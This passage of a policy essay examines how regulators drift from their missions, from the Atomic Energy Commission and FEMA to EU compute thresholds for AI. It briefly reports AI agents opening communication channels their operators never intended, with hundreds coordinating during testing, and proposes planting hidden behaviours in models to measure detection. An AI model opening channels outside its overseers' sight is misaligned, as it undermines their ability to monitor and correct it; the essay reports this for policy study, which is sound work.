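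### Promoting and regulating nuclear power

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for making nuclear weapons, encouraging a commercial nuclear industry, and protecting the public from that industry's hazards. The official history, *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), quotes a commissioner who feared in 1955 that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

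In January 1956 a group of utilities applied to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to build a fast breeder reactor, a type that makes more fuel than it burns, on Lake Erie within 30 miles of Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reported that nobody yet knew enough to be sure the reactor could run there safely. That June a congressman accused the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, of having little progress to show. Strauss's staff had not finished reviewing the application, but he replied that the group would break ground on 8 August and that he intended to be at the ceremony.

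The AEC refused to give Michigan's governor the panel's report. On 2 August it voted three to one to grant a permit, on condition that the company settle the safety questions before running the reactor. One commissioner said that waiting "might delay a very important program". Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though without a dangerous release of radiation.

According to Walker and Wellock, the AEC wrote its rules with care and never said that accidents were impossible. It considered promoting nuclear power more urgent than safety, though not more important, and found "tangible signs of progress" more compelling than questions about accidents that had not happened. This is close to what the multitask model predicts, although commissioners received no bonuses for approving reactors.

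The pressure increased when utilities began ordering reactors in large numbers. Between 1965 and 1970 the regulatory staff grew by about 50 per cent and its caseload by about 600 per cent, which left each person with nearly five times as much work. The new reactors were much bigger, and the AEC's experts realised that a melted core might break through the containment building, so protecting the public now depended on the emergency cooling system, which nobody had properly tested.

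The AEC was building a reactor in Idaho for such tests, but it moved money from that project and other safety research to the fast breeder programme, despite complaints from its safety staff. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers ran small preliminary experiments on an electrically heated core nine inches long. About 90 per cent of the emergency water flowed out through the same break that had let out the original coolant. The experiments were a poor imitation of a real reactor, but the result was alarming enough to need a careful response. The AEC tried to keep the result quiet, even from the congressional committee that oversaw the agency, and published interim safety rules before its task force had finished studying the problem.

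By then the AEC had separated the two duties internally, putting its regulators under their own director in 1961 and moving them to a different location in 1963. But the same commissioners still divided money between safety research and the breeder, so the separation did not protect the Idaho project.

Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. By then, supporters and critics of nuclear power both wanted to separate the agency's promotional and regulatory duties, according to *Our History* by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). President Nixon had asked for a new agency partly because he hoped it would license plants faster. The NRC took over safety regulation in January 1975, and the promotional work went to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy.

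### The regulator after the split

The NRC had the final say on safety, so promoters of nuclear power found it harder to overrule. It still missed the fault that melted about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, in March 1979. Regulators had concentrated on the risk of large pipes breaking, but this accident began with a stuck valve, and the operators made it much worse. Similar faults had occurred at other plants, but nobody had connected the reports. A body with only one duty can evidently also overlook warnings that attract little attention. Afterwards the NRC set up an office to study plants' operating records and stationed at least two inspectors at every site.

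*Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) describes how the NRC survived attempts to dismantle it in the early 1980s. The agency kept its single purpose for nearly fifty years. Then in July 2024 the ADVANCE Act, which passed with large majorities from both parties, required it to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation does not "unnecessarily limit" the civilian use of nuclear energy.

President Trump went much further in May 2025 with Executive Order 14300. It directed the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months, rewrite its regulations and reconsider the basis of its radiation limits. It also directed the NRC to cut the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the panel that had objected in 1956, to the minimum the law allows. A second order that day directed the Department of Energy to approve some privately built test reactors itself, which put an agency that promotes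 nuclear power back in charge of their safety. In June Trump dismissed one of the NRC's commissioners without giving a cause.

According to a notice on the NRC's website, when the agency's funding lapsed, it stopped normal work but continued its critical health and safety functions and "essential progress" on activities named in the order. The agency now treated faster licensing, as well as safety, as work that could not wait.

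There is a good argument for the 2024 law. Critics blamed the NRC for years of delay under rules that mostly assumed one type of reactor. The public blames a safety regulator for accidents but hardly ever for the unseen deaths from coal smoke that an unbuilt nuclear plant would have prevented. A duty to consider those deaths could correct this bias. But companies waiting for licences can press for the new duty, while the old one protects future victims whom nobody can yet identify. The new duty will therefore probably gain influence at the expense of the old one unless somebody checks that both get proper weight.

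### Oil leases and drilling rigs

The Minerals Management Service, part of the US Department of the Interior, sold leases for offshore oil, collected billions of dollars a year in royalties and fees, and inspected the rigs. In 2010 it had about 55 inspectors for roughly 3,000 offshore facilities in the Gulf of Mexico. Since the 1990s it had asked companies to adopt safety management plans voluntarily, but it still had not made the plans compulsory when the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded on 20 April 2010. The explosion killed 11 workers, and oil flowed into the Gulf for 87 days.

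BP and its contractors made the decisions that led directly to the 2010 Deepwater Horizon blowout, and a better inspector might not have stopped them. But the presidential commission on the spill concluded that the pursuit of revenue had weakened safety oversight for years. The Interior Department split the agency responsible, the Minerals Management Service, into separate bodies for leasing, safety and revenue collection. The UK had made a similar change after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988, moving offshore safety from its energy department to its workplace safety regulator.

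The oil case is a clearer test of the multitask model than nuclear power, because officials knew exactly how much revenue came in. Most of the money went to the Treasury, so the agency's staff had little to gain from it except approval, but that seems to have been enough to draw their effort toward raising revenue.

### FEMA and the law that was meant to protect it

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which coordinates American disaster relief, became part of the Department of Homeland Security in March 2003. Congress had created the department after the September 2001 attacks, and most of the department's money for local emergency services went to preparing for terrorism. In July 2004 FEMA ran an exercise in which a hurricane flooded New Orleans, but it put off a follow-up workshop for lack of travel money. A year later the department announced that it would move preparedness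 work out of FEMA. The next month Hurricane Katrina flooded the city and killed well over a thousand people, and help came far too slowly.

Politicians were preparing for the last disaster they had seen. Terrorist attacks are rare too, so measured work had not simply displaced unmeasured work. The merger was not the only cause, either. FEMA had also failed badly after Hurricane Andrew in 1992, when it was independent. It had spent much of its effort during the Cold War on plans for surviving a nuclear attack. It did its best work later in the 1990s, under an experienced director whom President Clinton had given a cabinet seat.

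The Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act of 2006 left FEMA in the Department of Homeland Security but barred the secretary from substantially reducing its functions or diverting its staff and assets, except for temporary loans that do not weaken it. The act also requires FEMA's administrator to know emergency management and have at least five years' executive experience.

The government has since found ways around much of this without repealing the law. In 2025 FEMA had only temporary heads. One of them, Cameron Hamilton, told Congress in May that abolishing the agency would not be in the public's interest, and lost the job the next day. His successor, David Richardson, had no background in managing disasters. That summer the secretary required her own approval for any spending above $100,000. The department also sent some FEMA staff to help its immigration enforcement agency recruit,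 and it could call those transfers temporary.

The 2006 act did help to protect a programme of grants for disaster prevention, such as flood defences. The administration cancelled the programme in April 2025. A group of states sued, relying partly on the act, and a federal judge ruled in December that the cancellation was unlawful. Unlike most beneficiaries of prevention, the states knew exactly what they had lost and could afford lawyers.

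### How the World Bank added goals

A body can also lose its focus by taking on new work while keeping the old. The World Bank, founded in the 1940s to finance reconstruction and then development, began with loans for railways, ports and power stations. By 2001 it had added rural poverty, economic reform, schools, health, the environment, corruption, financial crises and rebuilding after wars. In *Foreign Affairs* that year, Jessica Einhorn, a former managing director of the bank, called this "mission creep". An article archived by Global Policy Forum quotes her as saying that the bank had embraced "an unachievable vision" instead of an "operational mission".

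According to Einhorn, the bank justified each new goal as a means to economic growth, its accepted purpose. For example, it argued for educating girls in Pakistan on the grounds that this would bring the highest economic returns. Almost anything good can be a means to growth, so the mandate came to rule out very little. After a failure, researchers would look for the missing condition, such as competent government, and the bank would make that a goal too. Each programme then had supporters who resisted its removal.

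In the example of 100 staff-days, ten extra jobs of four days each would take 40 days from the founding work, though nobody would have decided to cut it by 40 per cent.

Einhorn's account is an insider's judgement, not a measurement, and many of the additions were sensible. A road does little good if the government cannot maintain it. But her warning had little effect. In 2023 the bank's president described its mission in five categories with 18 subdivisions, according to *The World Bank and the International Monetary Fund Should Do Less*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

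An AI institute could drift in the same way, because almost any problem with AI can be described as a security issue. Fraud and child abuse images can easily be described that way, and so can unemployment, energy supply and the success of domestic AI firms.

### What separation costs

The first argument for combining duties is that it helps an agency attract experts. When the congressional committee that oversaw the AEC considered splitting the agency after the 1956 permit, the committee's staff advised against it, mainly because a purely regulatory agency would struggle to recruit. Nearly everyone who understood reactors wanted to build them. AI evaluators now have the same difficulty recruiting.

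Money and political support also matter. Ministers and companies want a body that promotes an industry to thrive, but few people support one that only restricts it. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, found that restructuring the Interior Department's new safety bureau had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in its investigations and enforcement. A government can split an agency and still leave the safety half with too few people to do its job.

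Promoters also have their own reason to care about safety, since a single accident can wreck an industry. The AEC understood this, and Three Mile Island later turned many Americans against new reactors. But the AEC still did not protect funding for the cooling tests, because an accident was a remote possibility and the breeder programme had a budget hearing coming up.

Combined duties therefore make the most sense early on, when few people understand the technology and the industry is too small to pressure the regulator. But governments rarely notice when that stage has ended. Congress did not split the AEC until 18 years after the agency issued the Lake Erie permit.

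Congress found a useful halfway measure in 1957. It made the expert panel a legal requirement, ordered the AEC to publish the panel's reports on licences, and required public hearings. The AEC disliked these reforms but accepted them because the same bill provided accident insurance that the industry wanted. Because the law requires the panel, the 2025 order could shrink it but not abolish it.

### Extra duties for the AI institutes

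The American AI testing centre belongs to NIST, which also works to spread AI through the economy. In December 2025 NIST launched two other centres, run by the non-profit MITRE, to promote American competitiveness and the adoption of AI in manufacturing and cyber defence for critical infrastructure, according to MITRE (2025). NIST announced in August 2026 that the manufacturing centre would speed up the development and adoption of AI agents. One of its projects aims to expand drone production tenfold in two years. NIST calls both programmes "two-year sprints".

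A tenfold increase in drones is easy to report to Congress, but the testing centre has no comparable result to report when its staff look for a dangerous ability and find none. Arvind Raman, as head of both NIST and the testing centre, was responsible for both kinds of work in August.

The parallel with the AEC is imperfect, because NIST does not license AI models and nobody has shown that it has moved money from testing to adoption. Some of the testing also helps adoption. Factory managers will want to know how easily an attacker can hijack an AI agent before they trust the agent with their machines, so *d* may well be negative for that research. But few of them will ask whether a much more capable model might deceive the people overseeing it. If the adoption work changes what the testing centre does, the centre will probably do more work on the reliability of today's products and less on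 loss of control.

In Britain the pressure comes partly from admirers of the AI Security Institute. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want it to help British testing firms, an industry they say already supports 12,500 jobs. Under their proposal, the institute would also help the government decide what to require of firms that test AI for critical infrastructure, and the UK Accreditation Service would then certify the firms that qualify. They acknowledge that this goes beyond the institute's remit as a security research body and would need a deliberate political decision. They also warn against overstretching its technical staff, and do not want it to become a research funder or lead the use of AI in public services.

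Leaving certification to another body is a sensible safeguard, because the institute would not be judging firms it had helped, but helping them would still take its specialists' time. Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, says the institute has over a hundred of these specialists. If ten of a hundred worked with British firms and fifteen on the standards and foreign advice that the prime minister has already asked for, a quarter of them would have left testing for work with more visible results.

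Ministers could refuse the new work unless it came with new staff, and could publish how many people are still searching for severe risks. The institute could also measure part of that search by having one team train a model to hide a dangerous behaviour and another try to find it without knowing what it was. Planted faults may be easier to find than real ones, but the success rate would give ministers a figure to consider alongside the numbers of firms helped and standards published.

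## When the technology outgrows the mandate

A public body can also fail its purpose while its staff keep doing the same work with the same care. If the world changes and the rule they apply does not, the rule can stop doing what it was written to do without anyone deciding that it should.

Hacker (2004), in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, found this happening in American social policy. The main programmes had survived repeated attempts to cut them with most of their rules intact, so most researchers thought the welfare state was stable. But the programmes dated from a time when the main danger to a family's income was the husband losing his job. Divorce, unstable earnings and part-time work had since become more common, so the same rules protected families against a smaller share of the things that could ruin them.

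Hacker called this "drift", but he meant only this one route to mission drift, so "drift by unchanged rules" is a clearer name. His textbook case is a clause in a 1974 law on employee benefits. The clause, which hardly anyone noticed at the time, exempted health plans that employers financed themselves from state regulation. Employers then rushed to set up such plans. As more Americans lost their health insurance, the states tried to extend coverage, and the clause increasingly got in their way. To keep their advantage, employers only had to stop Congress from revising the clause, which was fairly easy.

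The vetoes that protect a law from repeal therefore also block amendments that would repair it. In the earlier example, policy slid from 7 to 3 and only the president wanted to move it back. The House and Senate would refuse to amend the law whether officials or new technology had caused the slide.

Mahoney and Thelen (2010), in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, contrast drift with conversion, in which people put an old institution to a new purpose without changing its formal rules. The YMCA began as a mainly religious organisation, but as society became more secular, new leaders gradually turned it into a general community organisation. Conversion takes effort, but drift happens if people do nothing. Japan's Liberal Democratic Party, for example, held on to power partly by neglecting to give the growing cities more seats in parliament.

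Hacker expected drift where officials have little discretion, since staff who must follow a detailed formula can't adapt it to new conditions. Mahoney and Thelen instead expected it where officials have a lot of discretion, presumably because officials who can adapt a rule can also neglect it. The EU's rules for advanced AI create both conditions, because they set a fixed number but let officials decide when to change it.

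### Measuring danger by computing power

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer's chips perform to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 operations a second, would take about 29 days to reach that number. California's 2025 frontier AI law sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, or about 290 days on the same cluster.

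A developer whose model is over the EU's threshold must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can restrict a model's access to the market or fine a company up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

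Lawmakers had decent reasons to choose compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission, points out that developers can estimate compute before they start training, that outsiders can check the figure without seeing trade secrets, and that it tracks cost, so the duties fall on rich companies. Models trained with more compute have also tended to be more capable. Erben and colleagues thought this link had weakened, and that they would probably have given different advice a year earlier, but they still considered compute the best proxy available before a model is released. Heim and Koessler (2024), in an earlier paper also called *Training Compute Thresholds*, treated compute as an initial filter to be followed by closer examination.

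### How dangerous models get under the line

A developer can get more out of a model without adding to its training compute by letting it reason at length before answering, or try a problem many times and pick the best attempt. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) estimates that an ability requiring 10^26 training operations in a model that answers immediately might require only 10^24 in one that uses more compute when answering. The second model would be at a tenth of the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. The paper also found that none of the American, European and British thresholds counted compute used after training.

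Training a model to a given ability also takes less compute each year. Estimates of the yearly reduction range from 3-fold to 60-fold, according to *The Closing Window* (2026). Developers can avoid much of the remaining compute by training a small model on the answers of a large one, or by adapting an existing model. Adapting a model typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute used to train it originally, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

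A rule based on the training of one model also fails to distinguish between a single copy and several hundred copies working together. In *Artificial intelligence update*, the British minister for AI, Narayan (2026), told Parliament in September 2026 about several incidents from that summer. AI agents had opened communication channels that their operators never intended, and in one case hundreds of agents had coordinated through them over several days. All the incidents happened during testing or development, some with safeguards deliberately reduced, and Narayan said that standard security measures would almost certainly have prevented them.

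Meanwhile, the EU's threshold has started to catch models that are nowhere near the most advanced. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass it within months. This costs companies money and leaves the regulator with less attention for each model. A staff of 60 specialists could assign six people to each of 10 models, but only one to each of 60.

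### Whether to raise the line or lower it

Nearly everyone who writes about the thresholds wants them updated, but they disagree on the direction. Bertuzzi (2025) reported for the news service MLex that France and Germany have pushed the Commission to raise the EU's threshold and spare their own companies. *The Closing Window* concludes that governments must lower such thresholds as dangerous models become cheaper to train.

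Both positions make sense, because a threshold can be meant to pick out the most advanced models of the day or to catch every model with a particular dangerous ability. The compute behind the largest models has been doubling about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Suppose 10^25 was right for both purposes on the day a law passed.

| Job of the line | What changes | Right line after two years |
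|---|---|---|
| Pick out the most advanced models | Largest training runs double every six months | 1.6 × 10^26 |
| Catch one dangerous ability, slow estimate | Compute needed falls 3 times a year | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| Catch one dangerous ability, fast estimate | Compute needed falls 60 times a year | 2.8 × 10^21 |

The EU's law defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so raising the compute threshold would be consistent with the text. Erben and colleagues likewise advise using compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, because using it to track a fixed level of ability keeps getting harder.

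For a body with a catastrophic-risk mandate, though, covering dangerous models behind the frontier matters at least as much as covering the frontier itself. A model that could help someone make a pathogen does not become harmless when a better model comes out. Regulating one more developer achieves little if anyone can already download several models with the same ability. But if a mid-sized company reaches a dangerous ability before any open model has it, a threshold that rises with the frontier would miss that company.

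Regulators can't keep lowering the compute threshold for ever either. A good consumer graphics card manages roughly 10^14 operations a second, so it would need about 3,200 years to perform 10^25. If the compute needed to reach the same ability falls by a factor of 60 each year, the card could do the job in less than a year after two years of progress. If it falls by a factor of 3 each year, reaching that point would take more than seven years. One card lacks the memory for such work, so the real date would be later. By then no regulator could monitor everyone able to train such a model, and compute would be useless as a filter for that ability.

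### Who can move the line

| Rule | Line | Who can change it | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | 10^26 | Commerce secretary | President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | European Commission | Ansari still listed the old figure as in force in September 2026 |
| California's law of 2025 | 10^26 | State legislature, on yearly advice from a state department | First advice due by 1 January 2027 |

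The text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page requires the Commission to amend the EU's threshold "when necessary" to keep up with the state of the art. That wording sets no date, and the Act contains no formula for adjusting the number. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, although the European Parliament or the member states' governments can object. They can also revoke this power, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XI* shows.

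The Commission planned to brief governments on an update to the threshold in September 2025. Seven months later it still had not committed to one, although experts and governments had urged it to act. Raising the threshold would look like a favour to industry just as enforcement began, and lowering it would anger two of the largest member states. This is probably what Mahoney and Thelen had in mind, since officials have discretion and the easiest way to use it is to wait. Erben and colleagues propose regular review periods, which would at least make the Commission explain publicly why it had left the threshold unchanged.

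The US House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft from June 2026, adds a revenue test. Its main duties would apply to companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and had more than $50 million in revenue the year before, with a further category above $500 million. California's law also has a $500 million category, for its heavier duties. A revenue test is easy to check and spares universities and small firms, but revenue is a poor guide to danger. The draft would not cover a laboratory with $5 billion from investors and no product on sale, however large its model. And because a company would have to meet both tests, the revenue test does not extend the draft to models trained with less compute than the threshold.

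The draft counts fine-tuning and other later training towards the 10^26 threshold, which closes part of one gap. It still leaves out the compute a model uses when it answers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that this kind of compute has grown in importance and recommends that any legal definition be open to change.

Regulators could instead measure ability directly. A study in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposes combining the results of many benchmarks into one measure of capability. This would catch a small model that reasons for a long time, provided the testers let it. But nobody can run the tests until the model exists, and a developer who wants to avoid regulation has a reason to submit a weaker version. Benchmarks go out of date, so the regulator would have to keep updating them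 too.

### Reactors, inspectors and a reconstruction bank

American nuclear rules became outdated in the opposite way from the AI thresholds. By the early 1970s nearly every commercial reactor on order in the United States was cooled by ordinary water, and regulators wrote their rules for that type. The rule on emergency cooling, for instance, limits how hot the metal tubes around the fuel may get, but some newer designs dissolve the fuel in molten salt and have no such tubes. Designers of these reactors had to ask for exemptions or argue that a requirement did not apply.

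In 2007, the staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published a study of rules that would fit any type of reactor, but the agency did not write them. In January 2019, a law ordered it to write such rules by the end of 2027. When the staff produced a full draft in 2023, companies complained that it was more burdensome than the old rules. The staff wanted to include numerical limits on the added risk of death for people living near a plant, but the commissioners told them to let applicants propose their own measures of risk. The commission published its proposal in October 2024, nearly six years after the law.

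The delay was expensive for companies, but it did not leave unexamined reactors running, because a reactor needs a licence before it can operate. The agency could also still approve new designs under the old rules. In December 2023 it approved construction of a small test reactor cooled by molten salt, the first American approval in over fifty years for a reactor not cooled by water. A compute threshold, by contrast, lets developers sell any model it doesn't cover. An outdated rule is therefore much more dangerous where developers may do whatever it doesn't mention.

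The International Atomic Energy Agency had a problem closer to that of AI evaluators. Under the agreements it used from the early 1970s, a government declared its nuclear material, and inspectors checked that none of it went missing. This approach assumed that a country wanting a bomb would divert material from plants the agency already knew about. Iraq instead built a separate programme in secret. Inspectors visited its main nuclear research centre regularly during the 1980s without discovering that scientists elsewhere on the site were working on uranium enrichment. The agency learned how large the programme was only in 1991, after Iraq lost the Gulf War and had to admit inspectors with much wider powers. The technology had not changed much, since the Americans had used the same enrichment method in the 1940s and then abandoned it, but more governments could now afford to use it in secret.

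The agreements had always obliged the agency to ensure that safeguards covered *all* of a country's peaceful nuclear material. Its board of governors relied on this in 1992, when it confirmed that inspectors could ask to visit undeclared sites. North Korea refused such a request in 1993 and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1995 the agency added measures that it thought the existing agreements allowed, such as taking dust samples in places its inspectors could already enter. Broader rights needed new consent from governments, so in 1997 the board approved a model Additional Protocol, under which governments report on far more of their nuclear industry and let inspectors in at short notice, usually 24 hours.

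More than 140 countries have since brought the protocol into force, but each country chooses whether to accept it. Iran signed in 2003, never ratified, and stopped applying it in 2021. An evaluator that depends on voluntary access has the same weakness, because the developers with the most to hide can refuse it.

The German bank KfW began by channelling money connected with the Marshall Plan into rebuilding, then moved into export finance as the rebuilding ended. Parliament added lending to developing countries in 1961. After 1990 the bank financed the reconstruction of eastern Germany, and later it turned to small firms, housing and the climate. This was conversion combined with a good deal of open redirection, since parliament amended the bank's law several times. If the bank had been allowed only to repair war damage, it would have had to close or find more war damage to repair.

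The broad purpose also made the bank useful to ministers. The law governing KfW lets the federal government assign it transactions in which the state has an interest. Under this provision, KfW provided Germany's share of the first euro-area loans to Greece in 2010, and in 2018 it bought a fifth of a German electricity grid operator to keep a Chinese state company from buying the stake. Neither deal had much to do with promoting small businesses or housing. Outsiders partly checked the bank's expansion. Private banks complained that KfW used a state guarantee to compete with them, and a 2002 agreement with the European Commission required it to move its commercial export lending into a separate company.

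### A precise rule or a broad goal

Under a precise rule, companies know exactly what they must do and outsiders can see at once whether officials have enforced it, but the rule becomes outdated as the technology changes. A broad goal, such as preventing catastrophic harm from AI, still applies after the technology changes, but whoever holds power decides what it means.

The choice between a precise rule and a broad goal should depend mostly on how fast the technology moves and how often lawmakers update the rule. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a precise rule covers 90 per cent of dangerous models when it is new and that its coverage shrinks by a quarter every year. A broad goal covers 70 per cent under a government that believes in it and 20 per cent under one that doesn't, so it averages 45 per cent if the two govern equally often. The precise rule averages about 49 per cent over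 six years, so it is better if lawmakers renew it at least that often. If its coverage halves every year instead, they must renew it at least every three years, and the EU's number dates from 2023.

A broad goal can also be reinterpreted for the better. The American law that created the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission in 1964 was weak, more or less by design. Mahoney and Thelen describe how the commission's officials worked with civil rights groups to bring cases to court, where judges interpreted the law so broadly that it became one of the strongest of its kind in the world. Without needing Parliament's approval, the British AI Security Institute could use its wide remit to start testing autonomous agents, and ministers could end its work on bias.

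The EU tried each approach in turn. According to CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank on regulation, lawmakers first built the AI Act around the uses of AI systems, whatever the technology behind them. When ChatGPT appeared during the negotiations, they added separate rules for general-purpose models, with fixed compute thresholds. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. In principle this covers small models that reason for a long time, which fall below the threshold. But the Commission would have to name a particular company and defend the decision, whereas a threshold applies to everyone. The company might well come from one of the countries that want the threshold raised.

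## Which protections have kept public bodies on mission

Whoever controls a public body's leaders, money and publications can change what it does without changing its mandate, even if lawmakers wrote the mandate well and kept it up to date. Founders have tried to prevent this in many ways, from limits on dismissal to a yearly cheque for every resident. Most of the evidence on whether these protections work is correlational. A government that protects a body usually cares about its purpose, and that concern, rather than the protection, may be what keeps the body on mission.

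### Founding by statute

Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, found that 251 of the 426 American agencies created between 1946 and 1997 (59 per cent) were gone by the end of 1997. Lewis counted an agency as gone if the government had abolished it or had changed its name, location and functions together, but not if it had only renamed or moved it. An earlier, better-known study found only 27 of 421 agencies gone, but it started from agencies that existed in 1923 or 1973, so it missed those created after 1923 and gone by 1973.

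Agencies created by statute were about half as likely to disappear in a given year as those created by executive action. The yearly risk rose by about two-thirds when the president came from a different party than the one in office when the agency was founded, and it roughly doubled when one party held both Congress and the White House. The Bureau of Agricultural Economics, for example, had annoyed members of Congress with its cotton price forecasts and offended Southern conservatives with a survey in Mississippi. After President Eisenhower took office, his agriculture secretary closed the bureau and moved its work to two other agencies.

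*The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (Lewis, 2004) then compared other protections. Agencies exempt from the White House's normal budget review had an estimated 60 per cent chance of lasting fifty years, against 20 per cent for the rest. Agencies with a cap on how many of their leaders could come from one party were more than twice as likely as others to last that long. Fixed terms made the least difference. Agencies with them had about a 35 per cent chance of lasting fifty years, against 25 per cent for those without, and a gap that small could easily be due to chance.

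So control of funding may matter more than job security. But only 39 agencies escaped the budget review, and some were government corporations with their own income. Britain offers similar evidence. Between 1989 and 2012, ministers tended to close executive agencies that earlier ministers had created. Agencies that depended less on the budget were somewhat less likely to be closed, while missing performance targets did not increase the risk.

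Lewis controlled for the kind of work an agency did and for whether opposing parties held Congress and the White House when it was founded, but he had no measure of how many people wanted the work done. A popular mission could easily lead to both a strong statute and a long-lived agency, in which case the statute would explain less of the agency's survival.

The figures measure how long agencies last, but an agency can survive after drifting from its mission. Lewis explains the pattern by arguing that insulated agencies last because their policies stay close to what the middle of Congress wants. An agency could therefore reach its fiftieth year by following Congress away from its founding purpose. A mission can also continue after its agency closes, since the government nearly always hands a closed agency's functions to another one.

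### Limits on dismissal

A fixed term protects an official only if nobody can end it early. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the two remaining Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer protection law. The law allowed him to dismiss commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. He accused them of none of these and said their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

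In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), decided on 29 June, six of the nine Supreme Court justices ruled that the limit on dismissal was unconstitutional. They reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so the president must be able to remove anyone who exercises it. The decision overruled a 1935 precedent that Congress had relied on for ninety years to create independent commissions. The president can probably now dismiss members of dozens of commissions at will, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

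The ruling left some protections standing and others in doubt:

- On the same day, the Court upheld the protection for governors of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, because of its distinct history. That decision was narrow. The administration had failed to let the governor it dismissed argue her case, as the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* explains.
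- The justices did not decide whether the president may dismiss judges of specialised courts such as the Tax Court.
- They also said little about ordinary civil servants. Gillian Metzger, a law professor quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), called the ruling's language "exceptionally broad" and found it notable that it made no exception for the rules that protect federal workers from political dismissal, though other precedents still do.
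- An office that only investigates and informs may not hold executive power at all. But the older case that the justices cited for this described such work as an aid to Congress, so the exception might cover only bodies that serve Congress.

Anyone designing a safety body therefore faces a trade-off. If the body can make rules, punish companies or take them to court, the president can dismiss its leaders at will. If it can only test and report, Congress may still be able to protect its leaders from dismissal, but companies can ignore its findings.

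The Congressional Research Service listed other ways for Congress to limit a president's control of a commission. Congress could require a minimum number of members to be present or a large majority for a commission to act, so that the president's party could not act alone. Such rules stop a president from using a commission for a new purpose, but they don't prevent neglect. If a five-member commission needs four votes to act and the president dismisses two members, the other three can't do anything, which would suit a president who wanted no safety testing. Something close to this happened at the National Labor Relations Board, which protects workers' right to organise. Trump's dismissal of a member in January 2025 left it with too few members to decide cases for most of that year.

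### Independence on paper and in practice

The most evidence on legal independence comes from central banks. Many governments let them set interest rates without asking ministers, because ministers would be tempted to cut rates before an election and leave the inflation for later. Governments face the same problem when they promise not to build dams to protect houses on a flood plain, because they are tempted to break that promise once people live there.

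*Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) begins with a children's story in which Frog and Toad want to stop eating cookies. Frog puts the cookies in a box, but Toad says they can open it. Frog then ties string round the box and puts it on a high shelf, and Toad points out that they can climb the ladder.

"Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes" examined whether legal protections for central banks worked in practice. It scored the laws of 72 countries on 16 features, including how governors are appointed and dismissed, who settles policy disputes, and how much the bank may lend to the government. It then compared these scores with how often governors actually changed, and found the two almost unrelated. Argentina's law gave governors four-year terms, but by tradition they offered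 to resign whenever the government or even the finance minister changed, and between 1950 and 1989 they lasted about a year on average. Across all the countries, the legal length of the term explained only about 7 per cent of the variation in how often governors changed.

Six countries in the 1980s show how loose the connection was (the inflation figures are converted from the study's logarithmic averages):

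| Country | Legal independence, from 0 to 1 | Changes of governor a year | Average yearly inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany | 0.69 | 0.1 | 3 per cent |
| Peru | 0.43 | 0.3 | About 190 per cent |
| Argentina | 0.40 | 1.0 | About 320 per cent |
| Brazil | 0.21 | 0.8 | About 230 per cent |
| Japan | 0.18 | 0.3 | 3 per cent |
| Belgium | 0.17 | 0.2 | 5 per cent |

In the full sample, rich countries whose central banks had more legal independence had lower inflation. In developing countries, legal independence made no visible difference to inflation, while frequent changes of central bank governor were associated with high inflation. The two groups had almost identical median scores for legal independence, but governments in developing countries more often ignored the law.

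Neither result proves that independence lowers inflation. A government embarrassed by high inflation may sack the governor, so the changes of governor could be an effect of inflation as much as a cause. Voters who hate inflation, as many Germans did after the hyperinflation of 1923, may insist on both an independent bank and stable prices.

Even so, high turnover among a body's leaders is a warning sign that is easy to check. Cukierman and colleagues suggested that a central bank's independence suffers once its governors change more often than every four or five years, because they then change faster than governments do. Low turnover doesn't show that a bank is independent, since a governor who stays for twenty years may simply do as ministers ask. Cukierman and colleagues suspected this in some countries with very low turnover, including Iceland and the United Kingdom.

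### Keeping politicians off the board

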